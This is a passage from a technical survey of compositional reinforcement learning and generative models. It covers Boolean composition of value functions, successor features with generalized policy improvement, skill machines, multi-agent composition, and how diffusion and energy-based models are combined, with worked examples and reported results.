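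Composition then needs no arithmetic on Q-functions. "Or" is the union of two sets of goals, "and" is their intersection, and "not" is the complement. The agent identifies the composite task's goals and copies the corresponding slices. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof credit Nangue Tasse and colleagues with noticing, in earlier work, that only two forms of slice exist. Their own paper gives the formal proof and develops the method.

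An agent that knows the reward at each goal needs only one extended Q-function. *Towards Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Through Temporal Logics and Zero-Shot Composition* (Nangue Tasse, 2024) shows that the agent can take the stored value for a goal, subtract the old task's reward there and add the new task's. This also works when goals have more than two possible rewards.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof compared their goal-set method with the original one on grids with 4, 8 and 16 goals. With enough training, both reached the same returns, but the goal-set method reached them sooner. In the video game, the original method needed fewer training iterations per network, but not fewer in total across all its networks. Copying slices was also faster than combining whole Q-functions.

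Given this result, the three operators are still exact and the method can still solve new tasks without further learning. However, it doesn't need a logarithmic number of base tasks, because two are enough for any number of goals. The method works mainly because it learns how to reach every goal, and the logic only selects which of those goals to pursue.

Selecting slices also limits the effect of learning errors. Nangue Tasse proves that if every stored value is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, the maximum and minimum are too. The formula for "not" combines three learned values, so its error can reach $3\varepsilon$. Computing "not" by swapping the universal and empty slices instead keeps the error within $\varepsilon$.

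### When actions have random outcomes

The proof assumes that the agent can be certain of reaching the goal it chooses. Nangue Tasse's thesis gives a small example of what happens otherwise. A task wants goals 1 and 2, which are worth 1 each, but not goal 3, which is worth 0. The agent has three actions:

| Action | Chance of goal 1 | Chance of goal 2 | Chance of goal 3 | Best single-goal value | True value |
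|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Action 3 always succeeds, but the agent picks action 1 or 2. The slice for goal 1 gives no credit for ending at goal 2, even though both are goals of the task. The soft-maximum rule failed for the same reason in the earlier gamble.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof show that the problem can grow exponentially. In their counterexample, the agent has one action for every non-empty subset of goals. An action for a subset of $m$ goals takes the agent to one of them at random, at a cost of $0.5/m^2$. The paper's definition gives this term as a reward, but its calculations use it as a cost. Wanted goals give a reward of 1 and the others give 0.

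The best action always aims at exactly the goals the agent wants. Aiming at extra goals risks reaching an unwanted one, and aiming at fewer carries a larger penalty. For example, if the agent wants only goal 1, aiming at it alone gives 0.5, while aiming at goals 1 and 2 gives 0.375. If it wants both, aiming at both gives 0.875, and aiming at either one alone gives 0.5. Ten goals have 1,023 non-empty subsets, each with a different optimal action. In the worst case, then, no small collection of stored policies is enough for optimal composition.

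This is a worst-case result, and the example needs as many actions as there are subsets, so a robot with only a few possible movements may not face the same growth. The original paper reported policies that were optimal or very close to it, even when moves sometimes slipped in a random direction. In the newer tests, both methods stayed close to the optimum when slips were rare but fell below it as slips became more common.

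Negation made the original method more fragile. With 16 goals and a slip probability of 0.5, the goal-set method's advantage in return rose from 0.51 when 20 to 40 per cent of an expression's terms were negated to 1.34 when 60 to 80 per cent were. In the video game, which had only one task with a negation, the two methods performed almost identically.

*Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition* (2022) provides a bound for tasks that an agent has not seen before. The agent records which goals give the high reward and looks for a Boolean expression that produces the same set from its stored tasks. If it finds one and transitions are deterministic, the composed value is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. With random transitions, the thesis version of the theorem bounds the policy's loss by

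$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\big((e + m)\,R_\Delta + \varepsilon\big),$$

where $R_\Delta$ is the difference between the high and low goal rewards. The term $e$ is 0 if the expression matches the task and 1 otherwise, and $m$ is 0 if the task wants a single goal and 1 if it wants several.

When a task has several goals, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_\Delta = 1$, the bound is at least 200. But if the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end, no policy can fall more than 1 short of the optimal return. The bound is therefore almost uninformative for the combinations that make the algebra useful, though it is informative for single-goal tasks.

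### What "not" rules out

In this algebra, "not left" means that the agent prefers to end somewhere other than the left. It does not restrict the states along the way. Suppose the shortest route to the top-left goal in the example passes through the bottom-left room. The task "top-left and not bottom-left" has the same set of goals as "top-left" alone, so it gives the same controller, and the agent walks through the bottom-left room in both cases.

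Unwanted goals are less attractive to the agent, but they aren't ruled out. In the example, reaching a wanted goal earns 2.1 more than reaching an unwanted one and each step subtracts 0.1, so the agent will walk at most 21 extra steps to reach a wanted goal. If the top-left goal were 24 steps away, reaching it would give a total of $-0.4$, and an agent given the task "top and left" would stop at the bottom-right goal, for a total of $-0.3$. A designer can prevent this by increasing the difference between the two rewards. A contradictory task such as "top and not top" sends the agent to the nearest goal, because the algebra has no mechanism for rejecting a task.

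### Skill machines: ordered tasks and constraints on the path

Many instructions specify an order, such as "go to a button, then to a cylinder, and never enter a blue region". *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) expresses such tasks in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until" to Boolean logic. A program translates the instruction into a finite state machine that tracks which parts are complete. Planning over this machine determines what the agent should achieve next and what it must avoid meanwhile. The agent then uses a Boolean combination of stored skills for each stage.

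Ordinary goal-reaching skills cannot handle the "never" part. A robot that has learned to go to a button will cross a blue region on its path. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore add to the state a record of whether the robot has broken each constraint since the current skill began. This record is also part of the goal, so reaching the button without entering a blue region and reaching it after entering one are different goals. "Not" can then exclude the second.

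The number of possible endings doubles with each property or constraint tracked. Three kinds of location and one constraint give $2^4 = 16$ combinations. An office environment in the paper has ten properties, such as being in room A or at the coffee machine. Tracking a constraint for each would give $2^{20}$ combinations, about a million. The researchers tracked only one constraint, against breaking decorations, which gives $2^{11} = 2{,}048$.

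The resulting policy provably completes the task and respects its constraints if the environment is deterministic and every condition in the state machine is achievable from every state. A button surrounded by blue regions would violate the second assumption. Like a MAXQ policy, the resulting policy is only recursively optimal, so it may take longer than necessary.

In the office environment, the agent spent 100,000 steps learning 11 skills and then combined them to deliver coffee and mail or to patrol rooms. It performed near-optimally without further training, including on the longest task, which ordinary Q-learning failed to learn in 400,000 steps. Starting Q-learning from the combined skills gave the best results.

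The video game was harder because the skills came from neural networks. Average returns were still close to optimal, but small errors accumulated on the tasks with the most difficult constraints and sometimes caused failures. The proof assumes exact values, and the networks only approximate them. If a network overestimates the value of reaching the button after entering a blue region, the robot may drive through one.

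## How do successor features compose policies instead?

The methods described so far combine optimal value functions, each of which rests on the assumption that the agent will go on to act optimally for one particular task. This assumption may fail when the task changes. An alternative is to store what a policy brings about, whatever the task, and use that to calculate how much reward the policy would collect under a new reward function. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) turned this idea into a method for reusing policies in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. In *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (2020), Barreto, Hou and colleagues compare the aim to cooking, where people do not relearn how to chop, peel and stir for each new recipe.

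### One set of predictions for many rewards

Suppose that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of $d$ features:

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^\top w.$$

The features $\phi$ might record events such as picking up a red object or entering a room. The weights $w$ give the worth of each event, so they define the task. The successor features of a policy $\pi$ are the discounted sums of features that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$:

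$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\phi_t\Big].$$

Since $w$ does not change along the way, it factors out of the average, and the value of $\pi$ on the task is

$$Q^\pi_w(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w.$$

For example, if a policy collects a discounted total of three red objects and one blue one, its value is 2 when red is worth 1 and blue is worth $-1$. If the two rewards are swapped, its value is $-2$. The agent can calculate both values without running the policy again.

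The formula is exact for random transitions and with discounting, because the Bellman equation for a fixed policy has no maximum over actions and is therefore linear. Todorov changed the control problem to remove the maximum. Successor features can be used on the original problem, but they don't predict its optimal value.

$\psi^\pi$ satisfies a Bellman equation with the features in place of the reward, so an agent can learn it with any method that learns values. For a new task, the agent needs only $w$, which it can estimate by fitting observed rewards to the features.

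### Generalized policy improvement

An agent with $n$ stored policies can now calculate the value of each one on the new task. In generalized policy improvement (GPI), it takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a\,\max_i\,Q_i(s,a),$$

where $Q_i$ is the value of policy $\pi_i$ on the new task. The agent repeats this comparison in every state, so it may follow one stored policy's advice now and another's later.

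The improvement theorem guarantees that the new policy is at least as good as every stored one, from every state. Let $Q_{\max}(s,a)$ be the largest of the $Q_i(s,a)$. For any stored policy $i$,

$$r(s,a) + \gamma E\big[\max_{a'}Q_{\max}(s',a')\big] \;\ge\; r(s,a) + \gamma E\big[Q_i(s',\pi_i(s'))\big] = Q_i(s,a).$$

This holds for all $i$, so the left-hand side is at least $Q_{\max}(s,a)$. The left-hand side is also the value of taking $a$, following the GPI policy for one step and collecting $Q_{\max}$ from there. Following the GPI policy for one more step therefore never lowers the total. Repeating the argument for more and more steps brings the total to $Q^\pi$, the value of following the policy forever, so $Q^\pi \ge Q_{\max}$.

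The GPI policy can be better than all the stored policies when different ones are best in different states. If every stored value is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, the guarantee weakens by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

### How close to the optimum?

Being no worse than the stored policies is a weak guarantee if they are all bad at the new task. Barreto and colleagues therefore also bound the distance from the optimum. If each stored policy is optimal for its own weights $w_j$, the loss on a task with weights $w$ is at most

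$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_j\|w - w_j\| + \varepsilon\Big),$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of the feature vector. Suppose $\gamma = 0.95$, the stored values are exact, and the feature and weight vectors have lengths of at most 1. A stored task at a distance of 0.1 limits the loss to 4. At a distance of 1 the bound is 40, which carries no information, because all returns lie between $-20$ and 20 anyway.

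Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extend the bound to rewards that no choice of weights reproduces exactly. The agent uses the nearest reward $\hat r$ that the features can express, and its loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\max|r - \hat r| + \min_j\max|\hat r - r_j| + \varepsilon\Big).$$

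The first term is the part of the reward that the features cannot express, and the second is the distance from the part they can express to the nearest stored task.

The same paper shows that the rewards of the stored tasks can serve as the features, so a designer does not have to invent them. If the tasks include as many linearly independent rewards as there are underlying features, each feature is a weighted sum of those rewards, and the rewards can therefore express any task the features could. Component $j$ of the successor features for policy $i$ is then the ordinary value function of policy $i$ on task $j$.

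### Four rooms and a reaching arm

Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated space with four rooms, where an agent picks up objects on its way to a goal. The objects belong to three classes. Every 20,000 steps, the reward for each class changes to a random number between $-1$ and 1. Across 250 such tasks, the successor-feature agent earned more than twice the average return of probabilistic policy reuse, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning.

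The agent kept learning during each task, so this comparison measures faster learning as well as immediate reuse. The versions that had to learn their features from data gathered in the first 20 tasks seemed to reach good performance sooner than the version with exact features, possibly because the learned features were active almost everywhere and gave a denser learning signal.

In another test, an agent with a deep network trained to move a simulated two-joint arm to 4 of 12 target positions. Its returns on those four quickly became near-optimal, and its returns on the other eight also improved, although it learned no policies specifically for them. But the features were the negative distances to all 12 targets, so the agent observed the rewards of the test tasks throughout training. It could not do this for a task nobody had anticipated.

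In their 2018 paper, Barreto and colleagues move the object-collecting task to a three-dimensional world that the agent sees through first-person images. They report that the agent has very good policies on new tasks almost immediately.

### An action that GPI misses

The three-door example from earlier sections shows where GPI falls short. The robot again starts one step back from the doors, but it can now also leave immediately through a side exit, for a reward of $-4$ in both tasks. The new task's reward is the average of the two tasks' rewards, with no discounting or entropy term.

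| Behaviour | Value on task A | Value on task B | Value on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A's policy (left door) | 0 | $-10$ | $-5$ |
| Task B's policy (right door) | $-10$ | 0 | $-5$ |
| Middle door | $-3$ | $-3$ | $-3$ |
| Side exit | $-4$ | $-4$ | $-4$ |

The middle door is second best in each task and best for their average. At the start, GPI evaluates stepping forward as if the robot would then follow one of the stored policies. This gives the step a value of $-5$, so GPI takes the side exit. If the robot were already in front of the doors, GPI would compare all three and pick the middle one. GPI misses the best behaviour only when a later choice has to differ from what every stored policy would do.

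Averaging composition overestimates the optimal value, whereas GPI underestimates it. As shown earlier, averaging composition values stepping forward at 0 because it averages each policy's value on its *own* task. GPI averages the values of *one* policy on both tasks. Following that policy achieves this average, so it can't exceed the optimum.

Either error can lead to the wrong choice, depending on the side exit's reward. If the reward is $-4$, averaging sends the robot forward and then through the middle door, which is optimal. If it is $-2$, averaging still sends the robot forward, but GPI correctly takes the exit. In general, GPI chooses wrongly when the exit's reward is between $-5$ and $-3$, and averaging does when it is between $-3$ and $0$. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function* describes a method by Kim and colleagues (2022) that keeps GPI's estimates between a lower and an upper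 bound, and reports that this improves transfer.

A second round of GPI would also find the middle door. The GPI policy takes that door when it gets there, so its value for stepping forward is $-3$. But the agent must first learn the successor features of this new policy, so the solution is no longer zero-shot. Barreto and colleagues note that from then on, the new policy dominates the older ones and further rounds are ordinary policy improvement.

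### The maximum-entropy version

Hunt and colleagues extend GPI to entropy-regularized agents. They add the policy's future entropy, multiplied by the temperature, to every component of its successor features. The weights of the new task must then sum to 1, so that the entropy counts exactly once. (Storing the entropy as a separate component, with its weight fixed at 1, would remove this restriction.) The new policy is

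$$\pi(a|s) \propto \exp\big(\max_i Q_i(s,a)/\tau\big),$$

and its soft Q-function is again at least as high as every $Q_i$. The proof follows the earlier one. Starting from $Q_{\max}$, one step under the new policy is worth more than one step under $\pi_i$ by $\gamma\tau$ times the average of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi)$ at the next state, which is never negative.

At a temperature of 1, with a reference policy that picks each door equally often, maximum-entropy GPI gives the step towards the doors a value of $-5.81$, below the true value of $-3.86$. Averaging gave $-1.05$ before divergence correction. In Hunt and colleagues' continuous-control tests, GPI's performance depended noticeably on the temperature.

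### Compared with adding desirabilities

GPI applies to a much wider range of problems than the composition theorem, but it guarantees less.

| | Sum of desirabilities | Successor features with GPI |
|---|---|---|
| What the tasks share | Passive dynamics, state costs, boundary, temperature | Transitions, features, discount factor |
| What may differ | Final costs | Any reward that is linear in the features |
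| How rewards combine | Soft maximum of final rewards | Weighted sum, with negative weights allowed |
| Random transitions | Exact if the controller can reweight every outcome, at a KL cost | Allowed |
| Storage per component | One function | One function per feature |
| Guarantee | Optimal | At least as good as the best stored policy |

The difference in rewards matters whenever a task's reward depends on the path taken. With successor features, a task that penalises each step on wet floor needs only a feature for wet floor and a negative weight. The composition theorem can include such a penalty only if every component task has the same one.

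Successor features are also more accurate when outcomes are random. In the earlier gamble, both goals were worth $-0.675$ in the composite task, but the soft-maximum rule gave the gamble a value of $-2$. With one feature per goal, the gamble's successor features are $(0.5, 0.5)$, which give the correct value of $-0.675$. They hold each goal's probability separately from the rewards, while a stored optimal value combines the probabilities with one task's rewards.

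GPI, however, needs a stored policy whose later behaviour suits the new task. In the corridor with an exit at each end, the two desirability functions produce the optimal controller for every pair of exit costs, including controllers that let the system drift. GPI can only guarantee a result as good as one of the two original controllers would achieve.

### Choosing which policies to store

GPI is optimal if the library contains an optimal policy for every possible task. For a finite problem, a finite library is enough. Each policy's value is linear in $w$, and the optimal value is the largest of these linear functions, so its graph consists of finitely many flat pieces. A library with one optimal policy for each piece covers all possible weights.

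Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) combine successor features with a procedure called optimistic linear support, which looks for the missing pieces. In the doors example, let task A have weight $b$ and task B weight $1-b$. The left door is then worth $-10(1-b)$, the right door $-10b$ and the middle door $-3$. The search runs as follows:

1. It starts with the optimal policies for $b = 0$ and $b = 1$, which use the right and left doors.
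2. The two lines cross at $b = 0.5$, where both policies earn $-5$. Because the optimal value is convex in $b$, it can be at most 0 there, so there may be up to 5 to gain.
3. Solving the task at $b = 0.5$ yields the middle door, with a value of $-3$.
4. The new crossings are at $b = 0.3$ and $b = 0.7$. Solving the tasks there brings no improvement, so three policies cover every mixture of the two tasks from this starting state.

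However, a problem with many features may have a very large number of pieces, and the agent has to solve a full task for each one. Barreto and colleagues suggest a rule that needs less computation, which stores a new policy only if its weights are far enough from those already in the library. Borsa and colleagues (2018) instead train a single network, called a universal successor feature approximator, to predict successor features for a range of policies. The network can evaluate policies it has not stored separately, but its predictions for them rely on generalisation.

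The choice of library also affects GPI's predictions about people. In *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, a GPI model that considers every policy experienced in training makes the same predictions as full planning. A model restricted to the policies that were optimal in training makes different predictions, and the paper uses this model to distinguish reuse from planning.

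A small library can also do more if the weights change during the task. In *The Option Keyboard* (2019), Barreto, Borsa and colleagues let a higher-level controller choose weights, which GPI turns into behaviour until the controller chooses again. In the doors example, the controller could first set the weights for task A alone, which sends the robot forward, and then switch to the average, which selects the middle door. The robot needs no new policies, but the controller has to learn when to switch.

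### When each agent in a team composes separately

Several recent methods for teams let each agent apply GPI to its own stored policies. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, prove that the improvement theorem does not hold in this setting. They call a composition rule "safe" if the team's return is never lower than that of the best stored joint policy. A team using a safe rule can still cause harm that its reward leaves out, and this kind of safety is different from a proof that a controller avoids forbidden states.

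Their counterexample has two agents and two steps. Each agent's reward depends on its own action and the current state, but both agents' first actions together determine the second state.

| Behaviour | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best stored joint policy | 134 | 153 | 287 |
| Each agent applies GPI separately | 93 | 175 | 268 |
| GPI over joint actions (optimal) | 108 | 213 | 321 |

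Agent 2 changes its first action because this raises its own return from 153 to 175. The change leads to a different second state, in which agent 1's total is only 93. Agent 1 had chosen its action using a stored value of 134, which was calculated assuming agent 2 would follow the stored policy. Zhao and Li call such values stale.

The agents' library also contains a joint policy worth 213, so in this example the team does worse than the better stored policy but no worse than the other. If the library held only the policy worth 287, the agents would make the same choices and do worse than that policy.

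Stale values only partly explain the result in this example. Agent 2's estimate was accurate but left out the loss to agent 1. If each agent had compared the stored values of the team's total return, both would have chosen the optimal actions and the team would have earned 321. But comparing team totals can also fail. Suppose either agent can raise the team's return from 1 to 2 by switching alone, but the return falls to 0 if both switch. Both agents would then switch, and the team would get 0.

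Zhao and Li give two conditions that together restore the guarantee. The agents' separate choices must together form the best joint action, and the stored values must stay correct after teammates change their behaviour. The values stay correct if each agent's next state and reward depend only on its own state and action, in which case the team's problem amounts to several single-agent problems. Intersections in a traffic network are not independent in this way, because a queue at one can block the next.

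The alternative is a synchronized rule that, in each state, picks the stored joint policy with the highest value and has every agent follow it. The team then acts like a single agent, so the single-agent argument applies. But this rule cannot combine one agent's part of a stored policy with another agent's part of a different one. Zhao and Li therefore also train a composer, a small network that chooses a stored policy for each agent, taking that agent's teammates into account.

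In one test, two agents on a 5-by-5 grid collected rewards in the same area for 40 steps. When both tried to enter the same cell, they collided with a set probability, and the agent that could not move received a penalty of 2. The table shows the team's return.

| Collision probability | Separate GPI | Synchronized | Learned composer | Retrained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.77 | 31.52 | 38.44 | 37.56 |
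| 0.5 | 21.04 | 31.27 | 30.94 | 31.08 |
| 1 | 7.07 | 31.24 | 31.18 | 30.33 |

With five agents and certain collisions, the return of separate GPI fell to $-37.00$. When the agents' rewards lay in different areas, separate GPI did much better than the synchronized rule. With two agents, its return was about 38, compared with 23 for the synchronized rule.

The collapse is weaker evidence for stale values than it appears. The features did not include the collision penalty, so neither fixed rule could account for it, however well the rule coordinated the agents. When Zhao and Li added a joint policy that sent both agents to the contested spot, the synchronized rule chose it and its return fell from 31.24 to 7.08, almost the same as for separate GPI. They describe the synchronized rule as unconditionally safe, but its guarantee holds only when the features capture the whole reward. The composer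 had an advantage because it trained for 1,000 episodes with the penalty.

The other test simulated traffic signals at 196 intersections. When all the intersections shared one goal, 518 vehicles completed their trips with the composer, compared with 368 with separate GPI and 356 with the synchronized rule. When the intersections had different goals, the figures were 483, 337 and 352. The two fixed rules performed almost equally well, so the traffic test does not show separate GPI failing as it does in the counterexample.

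## Do diffusion and energy-based models compose in the same way?

A generative model learns a probability distribution from examples, such as photographs or recorded robot movements, and draws new samples from it. Researchers often combine these models after training, for instance using a model of horses and a model of beaches to generate an image of a horse on a beach. For energy-based and diffusion models, the exact rule for generating samples that fit either model is the same as the controller mixing rule. The usual rule for generating samples that fit both is only approximate, and part of its error is the same error that comes from averaging Q-functions.

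### Energies, scores and noise

An energy-based model assigns an energy $E(x)$ to every sample $x$, and its density is $p(x) \propto \exp(-E(x))$. Low energy means high probability, just as a low cost-to-go means high desirability. The constant that makes the density integrate to 1 is usually too hard to compute, but Langevin sampling works without it. It starts from random noise and repeatedly takes a small step down the energy gradient, adding a little fresh noise each time.

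The direction of those steps is the score, $\nabla\log p(x) = -\nabla E(x)$. A diffusion model learns scores directly. During training, a program adds Gaussian noise to the examples, and a network learns to predict the noise, which amounts to learning the score of the noised distribution at every noise level. To generate a sample, the program starts from pure noise and removes it gradually:

$$dx = \sigma^2\,\nabla\log p_s(x)\,dt + \sigma\,d\omega,$$

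where $p_s$ is the data density after noise of variance $s$, and $s$ falls to zero along the way. (Many models also shrink the data while adding noise, which gives the equation an extra term.)

This drift is also the optimal control for a problem with passive dynamics that only add noise, no running cost, and a final cost of $-\log p(x)$. By the path formula, the desirability $z(x)$ is the average of $p$ over the endpoints of random paths from $x$, which equals $p_s(x)$. The optimal force $\sigma^2\nabla z/z$ is therefore $\sigma^2\nabla\log p_s(x)$. The widening Gaussians in Todorov's LQG examples are noised densities of this kind, up to a constant factor.

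### Mixtures follow the controller's rule

Suppose a mixture has density $p = \sum_k w_k p_k$. Adding noise to a sample from it is the same as picking a component and adding noise to a sample from that, so the noised mixture is the mixture of the noised components. Taking the gradient of its logarithm gives

$$\nabla\log p_s(x) = \sum_k m_k(x)\,\nabla\log p_{k,s}(x), \qquad m_k(x) = \frac{w_k\,p_{k,s}(x)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_{j,s}(x)}.$$

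These are the shares of the composite controller, with noised densities in place of desirabilities, and the rule is exact at every noise level.

For example, consider an equal mixture of $N(-1,1)$ and $N(1,1)$, where $N(\mu,v)$ is the Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$. At $x = 1$, the right-hand component's share of the density is 0.88 without noise and 0.73 after adding noise of variance 1. With the noise, the component scores are $-1$ and 0, so the mixture's score is $-0.27$. Fixed shares of one half would give $-0.5$.

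The shares depend on densities, but an ordinary diffusion network provides only scores. Multiplying a density by a constant leaves its score unchanged but changes its share, just as adding a constant to a cost-to-go changes a controller's share. In *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2023), Du, Durkan and colleagues therefore train diffusion models that output an energy, and assume that the components' normalising constants are equal. In *The Superposition of Diffusion Models Using the Itô Density Estimator* (2024), Marta Skreta and colleagues instead estimate each model's log-density while generating the sample.

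The rule is useful when "or" is part of a longer expression, such as "a horse, and either a sandy beach or grass plains". Sampling from a plain mixture doesn't require the rule, because one can pick component $k$ with probability $w_k$ and run it alone.

### Why summed scores miss the product

To generate samples with both properties, researchers usually multiply the densities, so a sample is likely only if it is likely under every component. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so without noise the score of the product is the sum of the component scores.

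With noise, the components' scores no longer sum to the score of the product. Multiplying Gaussians adds their inverse variances, so the product of $N(-1,1)$ and $N(1,1)$ is $N(0,\tfrac12)$. Adding noise of variance 1 turns this product into $N(0,1.5)$. The same noise turns the components into $N(-1,2)$ and $N(1,2)$, whose scores sum to $-x$, the score of $N(0,1)$.

| Noise variance | Variance of the noised product | Variance that the summed scores describe |
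|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 5.0 |

The summed scores pull samples towards the centre too strongly at every positive noise level. Reverse diffusion that follows these scores from a high noise level ends with a variance of one third instead of one half, even though both component models are perfect.

*Selecting Stable Sampling Dynamics for Compositional Diffusion* (2026) calls the sequence in the right-hand column the product-of-intermediate-experts trajectory. It ends at the correct product, but it differs from the sequence produced by adding noise to that product, which is the one reverse diffusion is designed to reverse.

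Two separate errors can contribute, one of which comes from sharpening. Multiplying two copies of $N(0,1)$ gives the same figures as in the table, even though the copies are identical. Averaging the scores removes this error because the target is then the geometric mean $\sqrt{p_1p_2}$ (rescaled to integrate to 1), which is no sharper than the components.

The other error comes from disagreement, and it is the one found in averaged Q-functions. Given a noisy point $x$, each model implies a distribution $\pi_k(x_0|x)$ over the clean points $x_0$ that $x$ could have come from. In the control problem above, this is the distribution of end states that controller $k$ produces from $x$. The average of the two noised log-densities exceeds the logarithm of the noised $\sqrt{p_1p_2}$ by

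$$-\log\int\sqrt{\pi_1(x_0|x)\,\pi_2(x_0|x)}\;dx_0 = \tfrac12 D_{1/2}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_2).$$

In front of the three doors, half the same divergence was the exact gap between averaged and true values.

As with Q-values, a gap that is the same everywhere does not affect the result. For $N(-1,1)$ and $N(1,1)$, the gap does not depend on $x$, so averaging the scores is exact at all noise levels. For $N(0,1)$ and $N(0,4)$, the gap grows with distance from the centre. After adding noise of variance 1, averaging their scores gives a Gaussian with variance 2.86, while the correct variance is 2.6.

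### And, or and not with energies

Energy-based models avoid the noise problem because Langevin sampling can work directly on the combined energy. Du, Li and Mordatch (2020), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, trained separate models for separate concepts and combined them in three ways:

- "And" adds the energies, which multiplies the densities.
- "Or" takes the soft minimum, $-\log\sum_k\exp(-E_k)$, which is how final costs combine in Todorov's theorem. It gives equal weights only if the normalising constants are equal.
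- "Not" subtracts a small multiple of the unwanted concept's energy from the energy of another concept. Used alone, negation produced chaotic textures.

They tested the operators on rendered scenes with one central object, and a classifier checked its position and colour.

| Models combined | Position correct (%) | Colour correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Position alone | 98.4 | 20.1 |
| Colour alone | 12.8 | 99.7 |
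| Position and colour | 80.1 | 81.3 |
| Position and not colour | 87.2 | 9.6 |
| Colour and not position | 3.3 | 97.1 |

Images generated with "and" met each requirement, counted separately, about four fifths of the time. If the errors were independent, about 65 per cent of the images would meet both. An older method based on a different type of model reached 15.1 per cent for position and 34.2 per cent for colour.

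For "or", the researchers combined two position models with individual accuracies of 87.5 and 81.7 per cent. An equal mixture would put the object at the first position in 43.8 per cent of images and at the second in 40.9 per cent. The measured figures were 43.2 and 41.3 per cent.

### From energies to diffusion models

Energy-based models are unstable to train and hard to scale, so Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, carried "and" and "not" over to diffusion models. They start from Bayes' rule. If concepts $c_1,\dots,c_n$ are conditionally independent given the image, then

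$$p(x|c_1,\dots,c_n) \propto p(x)\prod_i\frac{p(x|c_i)}{p(x)}.$$

The sampler therefore takes the unconditional score and adds, for each concept, a weighted difference between the conditional and unconditional scores. With a single concept, this is classifier-free guidance, the standard way to make an image model follow its prompt more closely. To negate a concept, the sampler subtracts its weighted difference instead of adding it.

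One test used CLEVR, a collection of synthetic images of simple solid objects. Each of the 30,000 training images contained one to five objects, but its label gave the position of only one. Liu and colleagues combined several conditions to specify several positions at once. For three objects, they report accuracy 24.02 per cent higher than the best competing method's.

### Correcting the sampler

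*Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* identified the mismatch between the summed scores and the score of the noised product, and proposed to fix it by taking several Langevin steps with the summed scores at each noise level. These steps move the samples towards the distribution that the summed scores define at that level, whether or not noising the product would give the same distribution. The last distribution in the sequence is the correct product, so with enough steps the samples end up following it.

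Du and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional product whose true density was known. They measured the samples' average log-likelihood under that density (higher is better). Reverse diffusion reached $-6.47$, and adding Langevin steps raised this to 1.79. Reverse diffusion with enough extra steps to match the computation used reached only $-2.92$, so the improvement did not come from computation alone.

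If a model outputs energies, the sampler can also use a Metropolis correction, which accepts or rejects each move according to the ratio of densities. This removes the error from finite step sizes. Hamiltonian sampling is related to the Langevin method but gives the samples momentum. The table shows the percentage of CLEVR images with every object in its specified position.

| Model and sampler | 1 position | 3 positions | 5 positions |
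|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, reverse diffusion (the method of Liu and colleagues) | 70.8 | 66.3 | 57.4 |
| Scores, Hamiltonian without correction | 79.1 | 73.6 | 62.3 |
| Energies, reverse diffusion | 71.0 | 62.5 | 51.0 |
| Energies, Hamiltonian with Metropolis correction | 91.6 | 80.1 | 72.7 |

On CLEVR, the best method beats the first row by 15.3 percentage points with five positions but by 20.8 with one, where there is nothing to compose. Much of the improvement therefore comes from better sampling in general, and the two-dimensional test is stronger evidence about composition. Sampling can also take five times as long, and an energy output doubles the memory and computation per evaluation.

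Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, keep the summed-score sampler but run many samples in parallel and give each a weight. For a product of two models, the logarithm of a sample's weight grows at the rate

$$\sigma^2\,\nabla\log p_{1,s}(x)\cdot\nabla\log p_{2,s}(x),$$

up to a term that is equal for all samples. A sample gains weight where both scores point the same way and loses it where they conflict. At regular intervals, the program duplicates heavy samples and discards light ones. In the Gaussian example, the rate is proportional to $x^2 - 1$, so samples far from the centre gain weight. This widens the final variance from one third to the correct one half.

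The correction is exact if the scores are exact and there are infinitely many samples. With large images, the weights varied so much that nearly all the samples in a batch became copies of a single sample. Skreta and colleagues either kept a single image from each batch of 64 or weakened the weights, which left about 16 distinct images out of 1,024.

On eight prompts, each for two objects in two colours, ordinary guidance scored 0.16 on an automatic check of objects and colours, and the two corrected versions scored 0.27 and 0.28. The comparison is small, and the corrected runs also used a guidance scale of 5.5 instead of 7.5, so the correction may not account for the whole gain.

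In a second application, they multiplied two molecule models, each conditioned on a different protein, to find molecules that bind to both. They measured the product of the two simulated docking scores, where higher is better, over 14 protein pairs. Averaging the model scores, as an earlier method did, gave 64.3. Squaring the product of the densities to favour its peaks gave 68.1, and adding the correction raised this to 75.5, with a standard deviation of about 23. Diversity fell from 0.88 to 0.81. The correction made almost no difference when the model scores were only averaged (64.1), but it helped when the target was much sharper than the components.

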